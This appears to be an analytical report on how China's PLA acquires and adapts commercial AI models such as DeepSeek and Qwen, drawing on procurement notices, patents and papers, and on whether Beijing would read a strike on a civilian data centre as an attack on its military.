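# The Chinese Military's Use of Commercial AI Models and Computing, and How Beijing Might Read Attacks on Civilian AI Infrastructure

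## Military-civil fusion and the question it raises about attacks

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy of developing the civilian economy and the armed forces together, so that the same technology, people and facilities serve both. The armed forces, called the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Artificial intelligence is an obvious place to apply the policy because China's best-known AI models come from commercial companies: DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, and Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models. American officials worry that whatever these companies build will reach the PLA. If Chinese officers rely on civilian AI to gather intelligence or direct troops, Beijing might also see an attack on civilian AI, such as one on a data centre, as an attack on the military itself.

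### How fusion became a national strategy

Chinese leaders have long wanted to join the military and civilian sectors, though at first resources moved mostly from the military to the civilian side. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the government pushed arms factories to make civilian goods, according to Liza Tobin, Addis Goldman and Katherine Kurata in a chapter of Frohman and Rausch (2025), *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military*. By the early 2000s planners wanted industries that could make both military and civilian goods, and in 2007 Hu Jintao, then the Party's general secretary, began to speak of "military-civil fusion". His successor, Xi Jinping, made it a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 Xi set up a central commission to run it and became its chair. The provinces created their own commissions, and the Party wrote the strategy into its constitution the same year.

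Military-civil fusion is a two-way flow of technology and other resources between the military and civilian sectors, according to a gloss in CSET's translation of *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, a Chinese government plan from 2017. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.) Washington's worry is the flow towards the military. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Kania (2023) argued that Beijing has concentrated the effort on new fields, including AI, where the American lead is not secure.

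Military-civil fusion covers shared facilities as well as shared technology. In June 2017 Xi told the new commission that its overall plan should cover "the integrated use of infrastructure, key facilities, and resources", according to the English text in China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017). The case studies in Frohman and Rausch include both kinds of sharing. China's civilian drone makers helped the PLA field its own drones, which will fly whatever happens to the civilian factories. The *Fujian*, China's third aircraft carrier, was built in assembly facilities that also produce merchant ships, some for foreign customers. BeiDou, the Chinese satellite navigation system, serves both PLA weapons and civilian transport. An attack that disabled the shipyard or the satellites would hurt both military and civilian users, whichever the attacker meant to target.

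The name soon became a liability for Beijing. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Later that year President Trump suspended entry for students and researchers with ties to the strategy and restricted investment in companies that support the PLA. By then Beijing had begun to drop the name. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (Martinson, 2026) found that Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019, and that it is missing from the five-year plans of March 2021 and March 2026.

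Martinson thinks Beijing kept the policy of military-civil fusion when it dropped the term, and his evidence is fairly persuasive. The Party kept the strategy in its charter when it revised the text in 2022. Shandong province's fusion commission was still active in 2025. A laboratory in Qingdao that a civilian marine institute and the PLA Navy's submarine academy had founded together removed "military-civil fusion" from its name but kept operating.

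Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, gives a slightly different account, in which Beijing shelved fusion and replaced it with something bigger, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". The phrase refers loosely to pooling economic, scientific, military and other resources across central and local government and the private sector for national goals. Xi first used it in 2017, but hardly anyone took it up. Cheung counted an average of fewer than 20 mentions a year in major Chinese media and on the defence ministry's website up to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had made it central to a speech to military delegates.

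The disagreement is mostly about labels. Cheung cites a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University who says the commission Xi created for fusion also oversees the new system. Tobin and her co-authors treat fusion as one component of that system. Cheung concedes that outsiders know little about the system's ultimate objectives, but he thinks one of its priorities is to let the defence establishment draw on national infrastructure such as transport and communications. Computing would be a natural addition, though he does not name it.

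Beijing publicly defends military-civil fusion by saying that other countries do it too. In December 2020 Hua Chunying, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called the integrated development of the military and civilian sectors common international practice and said that the United States had practised it since before the First World War, according to Xinhua's *China slams US remarks against military-civilian integration policy* (2020). She has a point, because armed forces everywhere buy from commercial firms. The American complaint is about compulsion and concealment. But if Hua is right, the problem of how a government reads an attack on its civilian technology applies to Washington as well as Beijing.

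### The people who would have to decide

*The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) describes the PLA as the army of the Party, not of the state. The Party commands it through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission had seven members after the reforms that began in 2015. By late October 2026, after a series of purges, only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remained, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). So very few leaders' interpretations of an attack would count. Wirth also judges that the PLA's closed decision-making encourages groupthink, which could make these leaders more likely to misread an ambiguous event if they had to interpret it quickly.

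Two forces come up repeatedly. Both have reported directly to the commission since April 2024, when Beijing dissolved the Strategic Support Force, until then the core of its information warfare. The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes their duties. The Information Support Force oversees the PLA's network information systems and provides communications for the whole military. The Cyberspace Force handles cyber and electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance (roughly, intelligence from networks and signals), and psychological and influence operations. If a civilian outage did damage military networks, the Information Support Force would presumably be among the first to know. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha also comes up repeatedly. It is the PLA's leading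 university for science and engineering, and its researchers publish on military uses of AI.

These bodies are preparing for what the PLA calls "intelligentized warfare", in which militaries use AI throughout their weapons, sensors and command systems to fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to influence what people think. *China Security Report 2021* (2020), from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, predicts that this will involve a command system in which AI analyses the opponent's intentions and passes the result to human commanders, who make the decisions.

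### Having a model and depending on a data centre

An AI model like those made by DeepSeek and Alibaba consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input (a question, a report, an image) into an output. To train the model, engineers feed it enormous quantities of text, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The weights stay fixed after training, and running the model, called inference, only involves passing new inputs through them.

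Training a model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. DeepSeek trained V3, a model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in just under two months. A single server with eight high-memory chips can run the finished model. Serving millions of customers at once takes far more hardware than that, but a military headquarters has far fewer users.

Some companies keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of these open-weight models. Anyone can download one, train it further on their own documents, and run it on machines in their own building (on-premises deployment), on a network with no internet connection if they like. A PLA unit can do this as easily as a university can, without the company's help or knowledge. The Pentagon, in a passage that DefenseScoop (2025) quoted,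 listed uses that make these models attractive to the PLA: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers, and tailoring content for influence operations.

Suppose a PLA unit downloads the weights of a company's model, and the next day somebody destroys the data centre where the company trained it. The unit's copy still works exactly as before, but the next version may come late or not at all. If the unit had instead been sending its questions over a network to a model running in that data centre, its system would go down along with everybody else's. In intermediate cases, the PLA might own its servers but keep them in a commercial building, or share a power supply or a fibre-optic line with civilian tenants.

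Strategists call this kind of sharing "entanglement", meaning that two uses rely on the same facilities or functions, so an attack on one also harms the other. BeiDou is entangled in this sense, but a model downloaded to a PLA server is not entangled with the data centre it came from.

### Five steps from an outage to an attack on the military

In one hypothetical case, a cyberattack during a tense week over Taiwan wrecks the cooling system of a large commercial data centre in northern China, and the machines shut down. The company that owns it trains AI models there and rents out spare capacity to customers including banks, hospitals and perhaps, through an intermediary, a PLA unit. The attackers wanted to slow Chinese AI development and didn't consider the PLA. Leaders in Beijing don't know the attackers' aim and have to decide what the target was.

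Chinese officials already have reason to think about attacks on civilian infrastructure. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the US Department of War was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

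For the leaders in the example to conclude that somebody had attacked the PLA's command and intelligence systems (the networks, sensors and software with which a military gathers information, decides and directs its forces), five things would have to hold:

1. The PLA has obtained the company's technology.
2. It uses that technology for command or intelligence, and not just for translating manuals or drafting paperwork.
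3. That use depends on facilities the PLA shares with civilians, such as this data centre.
4. The leaders believe that it does.
5. They infer from the outage that the attacker was going after the military.

If the PLA runs only downloaded copies of AI models on its own servers, its systems will keep working when a commercial data centre fails. Officers can report this to Xi, and Beijing ought not to see the attack as a blow against the military. But leaders who have spent a decade demanding fusion may assume that they got it, and subordinates may not correct them for fear of harming their careers. Beijing could then believe its military had been hit when no military system was affected. Conversely, a PLA unit could depend on a commercial facility through a contractor without senior leaders knowing until the system failed. In either case, the conflict could grow in a way the attacker never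 intended, which strategists call inadvertent escalation.

Even if Beijing concluded that an attack on a civilian data centre did not threaten the PLA, it might not respond calmly. The Department of War counts economic development among China's three declared core interests, so Beijing could treat the loss of a big data centre as a grave attack on the country. Whether Beijing would see a threat to the PLA is still worth considering separately, because a government that fears losing control of its own forces may feel it has to act fast.

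### What kind of evidence bears on which step

Evidence is easiest to find for the first step, whether the PLA obtains commercial AI, and gets scarcer with each later step. The best public source for the first is the PLA's own purchasing records. PLA units publish requests for proposal, which describe what they want to buy, and contract award notices, which name the winner. Researchers at CSET have collected thousands of award notices. Neither kind of document proves that the PLA used a product, and a request does not prove that it received one. Governments, chiefly the American one, have also made direct allegations about particular companies, but officials often do not release the underlying intelligence.

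Technical papers and patents by military engineers are better evidence of use, because they describe what was built and for what purpose, though a system that works in a laboratory may never be deployed. For dependence, the useful sources are surveys of where data centres are, who owns them and who could be renting them. Mobilisation law also matters because it lets the state call on civilian resources in war, so a facility with no military customer today might quickly acquire one.

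The leaders' beliefs are much harder to determine. The obvious sources are military doctrine and official statements, but Wirth warns that many key documents remain classified and that outsiders should read what Chinese analysts and media publish as communication on the leadership's behalf. Martinson describes a July 2013 speech to the Politburo about making China a maritime power, in which Xi called for faster naval modernisation. The state news agency's summary did not mention the navy, but the full text later went online through a mistake at Xiamen University. Readers of Chinese statements on data centres have to allow for similarly large omissions.

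Strategic theory, past attacks and wargames all bear on the final inference, from an outage to an attack on the military. Past attacks involved real governments under real pressure, but the technology was different and the government was usually not China's. A wargame can stage exactly the right scenario, but its players are not the people who would decide in Beijing, and they don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

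## Procurement records: what the PLA asks for and who supplies it

The PLA posts its public requests for proposals and contract award notices on an online procurement platform. Most of the AI contracts there are small. But officers who want bids from companies they have never dealt with must explain what they need, and some are surprisingly frank about it.

### How researchers turn notices into data

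McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, assembled what they believe is the largest dataset of PLA contracts for AI in any public study, covering award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They first searched for notices containing any of a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then used two methods to decide which of these notices were AI-related. They checked the project titles against a second set of keywords, and they gave each notice to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, with a definition of "AI-related". If the two methods gave different answers, a person read the notice and decided. The researchers also used the model to extract the project title, price, bidders and winner, and they checked a sample of its work by hand.

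Their definition of "AI-related" is broad. It covers hardware that might carry AI, such as autonomous vehicles, and any data collection or labelling, but excludes medical systems. The keywords for titles include general words such as "data", "server" and "simulation". An "AI-related" contract may therefore be for a drone or a flight simulator, and many have nothing to do with language models. The initial search terms include PanGu, Huawei's family of models, but not DeepSeek or Qwen. A notice for either would probably still turn up under "large model".

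The data are missing a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, and about a quarter of the notices give no price. From May to December, a period that avoids the missing months, the number of notices rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

Classified contracts are a much bigger gap, because nobody outside the Chinese system knows how many there are. The PLA would keep secret the kind of software that commanders would use to direct forces in a war, so its absence from the public notices would be very weak evidence that the PLA doesn't have it.

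Secrecy also affects which suppliers researchers can see. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul think the PLA publishes sensitive requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry (*China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026). The PLA has less reason to advertise to state-owned arms makers it has worked with for decades, so private companies are probably more prominent in the public notices than in its AI purchases as a whole.

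### A few large suppliers and many small ones

McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations. They looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two awards, and sorted them by self-described ownership. Companies that said they were state-owned enterprises counted as such. Universities and laboratories counted as research institutions unless a state-owned enterprise oversaw them. All other companies were "nontraditional vendors".

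Of the 338 repeat winners, 243 (72%) were nontraditional vendors, 55 were research institutions and 40 were state-owned enterprises. The 72% figure is the source of the often-quoted finding that nearly three quarters of the PLA's AI suppliers are nontraditional. The classification doesn't cover the more than 1,200 organisations that won only one contract, so the share among all winners could be different.

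Yet eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

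Both findings are true because there are many nontraditional vendors and most win very little. The 243 firms shared 764 contracts, about three each. Their contracts were small, averaging $170,048 where the notice gave a price, against $747,340 for state-owned enterprises. So although state-owned enterprises were only 12% of the repeat winners, they took more than 60% of the money that the researchers could trace to repeat winners.

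The counting method makes the contrast sharper. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations; CETC, for example, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. This cut the list of repeat winners from 439 names to 338. Merging is sensible, since a CETC institute isn't an independent supplier, but it moves big state groups up the ranking while reducing their number. If every subsidiary counted separately, the nontraditional share would probably be well below three quarters.

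McFaul and colleagues say many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Until 2021, iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that played a key part in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek then sold its shares, but its executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership. The founder of Sichuan Tengden, a drone company established in 2016, came from a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

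Many of the vendors are nonetheless new and small. Two thirds of them were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, around the time Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy. The policy may have encouraged some of the founders, but China's technology sector was booming anyway, and the researchers don't claim to know how much of the change the policy caused.

Both traditional and nontraditional suppliers sell products closely related to command and intelligence. iFlytek Digital won contracts for a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-support system. PIESAT, a listed satellite-data company, won a $572,622 contract for a system that uses AI to analyse large amounts of data. A CETC institute in Nanjing, which calls itself China's first research institute for automated command systems, won a $5.1 million contract for a system to build and combine large datasets.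 Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software to generate virtual targets that could help test how drones aim.

The contracts with published prices came to $535.5 million over two years. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so these contracts account for roughly a tenth of one per cent of military spending. Either the PLA buys most of its AI in secret or it was still mainly experimenting in 2023 and 2024, and both could easily be true.

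### What the requests are for

An award notice often gives little more than a title, such as "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". Requests for proposal are more informative because bidders need to know what to build. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, using much the same method as the award study. They had a language model translate the documents, read many of them, and consulted the Chinese originals of those they analysed. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later studies.

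For command, the PLA wanted software to help officers make decisions. One unit wanted a system for senior leaders that would predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and others wanted to help those leaders by forecasting unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Another apparently wanted several large models to work together on video, images, speech, text and code. Closer to the battlefield, a unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think such tools appeal to the PLA partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement.

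The targeting requests were mostly for finding, identifying and tracking targets. Officers wanted to combine radar, satellite images and video to follow ships, and to pick out submarines from sonar recordings. A few also wanted software to assess damage after a strike.

Much of the intelligence work was more routine. Units asked for software to translate Ukrainian documents, translate streaming audio and video, recognise the voices of important leaders, and write weekly and monthly reports. Language models are good at most of this, and a military with access to a strong model would have little reason to build its own.

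Cyber requests ranged from routine network monitoring to a platform that would lure intruders into decoy systems and trace them to their source. One unit wanted to test various kinds of encryption, including one called MISTY, probably a standard that Japan's government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may have old encrypted Japanese messages it would still like to read.

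The PLA also wanted tools for propaganda and for monitoring people, including its own soldiers. One request was for a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten languages. Another was for software to recover deleted data from phones and check payment records for signs of gambling.

These requests leave little doubt that the PLA wants AI for command and intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence that it uses AI for them. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests trials and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the proposals led to systems that worked. Reuters, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2025), similarly couldn't find out whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives.

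The share of requests that concerned command is also unknown. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by purpose, because some had too little detail and others covered several tasks. In a few of the requests about space, they couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or just the mathematics of orbits. They understandably gave no references for individual documents, which were sensitive and no longer online, but this makes their reading hard for other researchers to check.

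The totals of 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards don't show what share of the PLA's requests ended in a contract. One project can produce more than one request, because a unit may announce that it intends to buy something and later publish a tender for it, and some awards may never appear in public. Calculating the share would require matching individual requests to individual awards, which CSET's two studies don't do.

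### Notices that name commercial models

Both CSET datasets end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous. Some requests in them already named DeepSeek's models, but most published examples that name commercial models come from 2025 and 2026.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports "dozens" of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. (Sunny Cheung is not the Cheung who wrote about the integrated national strategic system.) Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, but could not verify all the documents Jamestown had seen.

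At least one later account has overstated the number of DeepSeek tenders. Cheung and Lau claimed only dozens. According to Reuters, Cheung analysed several hundred tenders in all, and by March 2026 *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), QOSHE's repost of an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun in The Diplomat, had turned that total into "hundreds of DeepSeek-specific procurement tenders".

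They also called the number of military AI notices relatively small, since the PLA's platform posts "around 25,000 notices every day". They give no source for this figure, which would mean about nine million notices a year, and it is a poor basis for calculating DeepSeek's share. Even if it is right, it covers everything on the platform, so the result would mostly depend on how much else the PLA buys. CSET's count of AI-related requests is a better comparison. It averaged about 375 a month in 2023 and 2024, or 2,250 in six months. A few dozen notices for DeepSeek would be between one and five per cent of that six-month total. This estimate is rough because the years and definitions differ, but it suggests that DeepSeek was a visible though small part of what the PLA was asking for.

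Two later sources describe individual notices in more detail. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) draws on procurement documents from the previous three years and reports requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report also cited PLA notices, which the Indian news agency IANS describes in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

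The table sorts the notices by purpose. When IANS gives a month without a year, the year is probably 2026, since news agencies usually leave out the current year.

| Purpose | Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Where the model would run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system", to support development work | On the servers it was buying | IANS |
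| Command | Not given | DeepSeek | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Intelligence | August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, finding key information, answering questions, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Sensor research | May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | On the chips it was buying | McFaul and Bresnick |
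| Cyber | March 2025, and perhaps again on 10 July | DeepSeek; the March notice adds "other large models" | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick; IANS |
| Propaganda | Not given | DeepSeek | Use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Office work | October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models that the PLA could adapt for local use | On a military office network | IANS |
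| Software development | May, probably 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models | Writing software and building AI agents | On an internal military network without internet access | IANS |
| Medical records | 2 July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Writing and checking records, and help with clinical decisions | Locally | IANS |

These examples show that PLA units have asked for commercial models for all these purposes, but they aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often. McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for limits on chip sales to China, and the chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of American government work, so both had reason to pick striking cases. The House report's table of contents, from the House Homeland Security Committee, lists a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published. Their claim that people linked to a PLA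 cyber unit visited Zhipu is separate from the purchasing records.

It is unclear whether the two cyber range notices are for the same project. McFaul and Bresnick date their notice to March 2025 and say it came from a unit in Anhui province. The House report's notice is from 10 July, and IANS names neither the unit nor the province. In English, both notices use the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The unit may have advertised one project twice, but PLA units also seem to borrow each other's wording. Probasco and colleagues found that requests for base security systems were "strikingly similar to one another". It is impossible to be sure without the original documents, so counting one project is safer than counting two.

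The January 2026 request is probably the most important evidence on whether the PLA uses commercial models in command, since it names both a command system and two commercial models. But the PLA wanted servers for development work, which suggests engineers were still building the system or at least adding to it, not that commanders were relying on Qwen to direct troops. The request about unmanned vehicles is closer to direct control of forces, but McFaul and Bresnick say little about it, and "command and control" could mean anything from planning routes to choosing targets.

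All of the notices with a known location for the model put it on a military network, on local machines or on hardware that the PLA was buying for itself. None of these describes a PLA unit sending its questions to DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own servers. The quantities are also modest. Sixteen H100 chips normally fit in two servers, which a laboratory can keep in its own building. McFaul and Bresnick say most of the AI chip documents they reviewed were for hardware on the PLA's own premises, though several asked for outside computing, including time on a supercomputer.

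American companies use the same models in much the same way. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States to help with customer support, and that it had not paid or signed a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. An outage at Alibaba's data centres in China presumably wouldn't affect Airbnb, or a PLA office running Qwen on its own network. The notices that say where a model would run are therefore evidence that a strike on a commercial data centre wouldn't cripple the PLA's AI, at least for the uses the PLA advertises.

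The latest notices also suggest that the PLA doesn't want to rely on one developer. In 2025, most requests that named a model were for DeepSeek. The January 2026 servers had to support both DeepSeek and Qwen, the medical system could use either, and the project on the isolated network involved four families of models. If units can swap one model for another, losing one company would matter less to them. With only three notices to go on, this is a guess until somebody publishes a count. A fuller CSET study of the PLA's language-model purchases, which McFaul and Bresnick described as forthcoming, could settle the matter.

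### 100 Trust's contracts and its ban

Private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA, according to Cheung and Lau, who suggest that private firms respond faster than state-owned ones. Sun argues that speed matters because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. Suppliers all have access to the same ones, so they have to compete on how quickly they can adapt a model and get it working on the customer's machines.

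One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company in Shanxi province with 266 employees and clearance to work on classified projects. The company says Xi has reviewed its products three times. Cheung and Lau describe defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), all for AI hardware, from the PLA and organisations such as the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. 100 Trust builds its machines mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and advertises that their core components are Chinese-made. It seems to be selling the PLA equipment to run models like DeepSeek's on the PLA's own premises.

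On 8 February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified materials in a bid. It banned the company from military procurement across every service for a year. The penalty also covered the company's legal representative and the agent who handled the bid.

Sun concludes that "something is deeply wrong" with the PLA's AI procurement if a company this well connected submits false documents. That is a lot to infer from one case, especially as he says such violations are common in PLA procurement. The ban could equally mean that the Cyberspace Force checks its suppliers. Sun doesn't say which contract the false documents were for, what was false in them, or whether anything 100 Trust had delivered failed to work.

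Sun makes a stronger case when he warns against judging Chinese military AI by the number of contracts. Demand is high and few suppliers have a proven record, so companies have an incentive to exaggerate what they can do, and the PLA may not discover this until it tries to use the product. Purges have also removed more than 100 senior PLA officers, many in cases tied to procurement corruption, and Sun thinks this has badly weakened the system meant to oversee such purchases.

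Exaggeration by suppliers could also lead Chinese leaders to overestimate how much the PLA's command systems rely on commercial AI. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it is easier to imagine because a company that submitted a false bid says it has shown its products to Xi three times.

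## Papers and patents: how military engineers adapt commercial models

Papers and patents by military engineers describe how to build what PLA units ask for, and sometimes how well it worked. But *Artificial Eyes*, Haver's (2025) study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, warns that organisations that develop or sell such tools probably have an incentive to exaggerate. Engineers may not publish disappointing results, and secret projects won't appear. These publications are therefore decent evidence of what Chinese military engineers know how to do, but they don't reliably show what PLA officers use every day.

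### From a downloaded model to a military tool

Commercial language models are trained on much of the public internet, but that training includes little about a particular army's procedures and nothing that happened afterwards. To adapt a model for military use, engineers usually download an open-weight one and train it further on military material. In *SALUTE* (2026), the South Korean team of Park, In and colleagues did this in three stages, using published American doctrine, government documents and defence news. They trained the model first on military text to teach it the vocabulary, then on instructions paired with good answers, and finally on examples showing which answers are preferable.

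However, training can't keep a model up to date. Haver cites an August 2024 article in the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, which argued that a large model can only draw on its training data and so can't replace fresh intelligence. The usual remedy is to connect the model to a document store. When an officer asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. Staff can add new reports to the store without retraining the model. Engineers also shrink the model if the available hardware is small, then install everything on a closed military network.

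Haver describes a patent that follows most of these steps. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state-owned arms maker Norinco, applied for it in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. The engineers start with a military model based on ChatGLM, an open-source family from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They collect intelligence from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical studies of weapons, and sort it into nine datasets. They use these datasets to build a searchable store, which they update in real time. They also build a set of example instructions from them, which military specialists check before the engineers use it for training. Users give the model a role, an instruction, context, data and a description of the output they want.

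According to the patent, the finished model could help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to judging whether the results were accurate. But an applicant doesn't have to show the patent office a working system, so the patent proves only that Norinco's engineers had a detailed and fairly sensible design.

ChatBIT is the best-known early example. In June 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published a paper on adapting Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work with public sources. ChatBIT's developers said it could support intelligence analysis, strategic planning, training and command decisions, but that current language models "hallucinated" (made things up) too much for direct use in public-source intelligence work. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) compares ChatBIT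 with Defense Llama, which the American start-up Scale AI built on another Llama model and trained on military doctrine and international humanitarian law.

When Reuters reported on Chinese uses of Llama that November, William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, said he didn't see how anyone could keep China away from such models, according to the Taipei Times. ChatBIT is now mostly of historical interest because Chinese companies publish far stronger models than Llama 13B, and engineers can adapt those in the same way.

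### DeepSeek for command and electronic warfare

Military researchers quickly took up DeepSeek's V3 and a related model, R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Cheung and Lau describe two papers that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology presented at a command-and-control conference in 2025. The paper on command says that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy needed for training by roughly 40% compared with GPT-4-class models, with no loss of accuracy. The paper on electronic warfare argues that DeepSeek could combine data from radar, satellites and drones into a live picture of the electromagnetic environment (roughly, who is transmitting or jamming, and where), so that commanders could change tactics sooner.

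The energy figure is hard to check because OpenAI has never published how much energy it used to train GPT-4. It also matters less to the PLA than it might seem, because DeepSeek has already paid for the training and a unit that downloads the model pays only to run it. Judging by their titles, both papers are largely about prospects, and Cheung and Lau mention no field trial in either.

A third paper, in the journal Aerospace Technology, says that DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on small platforms such as drones. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models each have 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), far too many for a small drone's computer. The claim may be based on the 37 billion parameters that the models use for each word. Using only those parameters reduces the calculation needed,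 but the computer normally still has to keep all 671 billion in memory.

Other military researchers were more sceptical. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy thought R1 was too big for small autonomous platforms. V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations from defence research institutes found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. Some tests used very few cases. If a model chooses the right target in 18 of 20 trials, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%.

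I find—

though this is only a judgement—that these complaints are more believable than the praise, because researchers had less to gain from making them. The network problems are also a clue to where the models were running. A model on the user's own machine doesn't need a network, so at least some of the evaluations probably involved a remote server, though it could have belonged to the PLA.

In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters included the claim in an October 2025 review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, carried by the Taipei Times, but couldn't verify it. To finish in 48 hours, human planners would have to assess a scenario about every 17 seconds, day and night, which no military staff does. The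 system's speed also doesn't show that its assessments were correct.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe their tests more fully in *IFPV*. They work at Zhengzhou University, and several also belong to the National Supercomputing Center in the city. Their system divides military planning among several AI agents, which explore routes, assess the situation and write the plan. It checks the plan against hard limits such as weapon range and ammunition, and a simulated opponent then tries to defeat the plan. Compared with asking one language model for a complete plan in a single step, this method improved mission success by 19.4% and cut costs by 41.7%.

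That is a low bar, because the researchers say a single model may write plans that sound coherent but are physically impossible. They ran the test entirely in a simulator. Their results suggest that dividing up the work helps, but don't show that the system plans better than a human staff or would cope with a real enemy. The researchers have published their code, so PLA engineers could try it.

A few projects have gone beyond papers and patents. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. But a public unveiling doesn't show that any unit has the vehicle, and Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

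### Intelligence reports and satellite images

Much of the published work on intelligence is fairly clerical. Haver found a 2024 patent application from the Academy of Military Science for a model that would write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Another academy institute proposed using large and small models together to produce cheap intelligence summaries. The academy's War Research Institute wanted to turn online news about politics and economics into a database of events. The National University of Defense Technology had a somewhat more ambitious plan, in which a user would ask for information about a target and an AI agent would work out how to process the satellite images.

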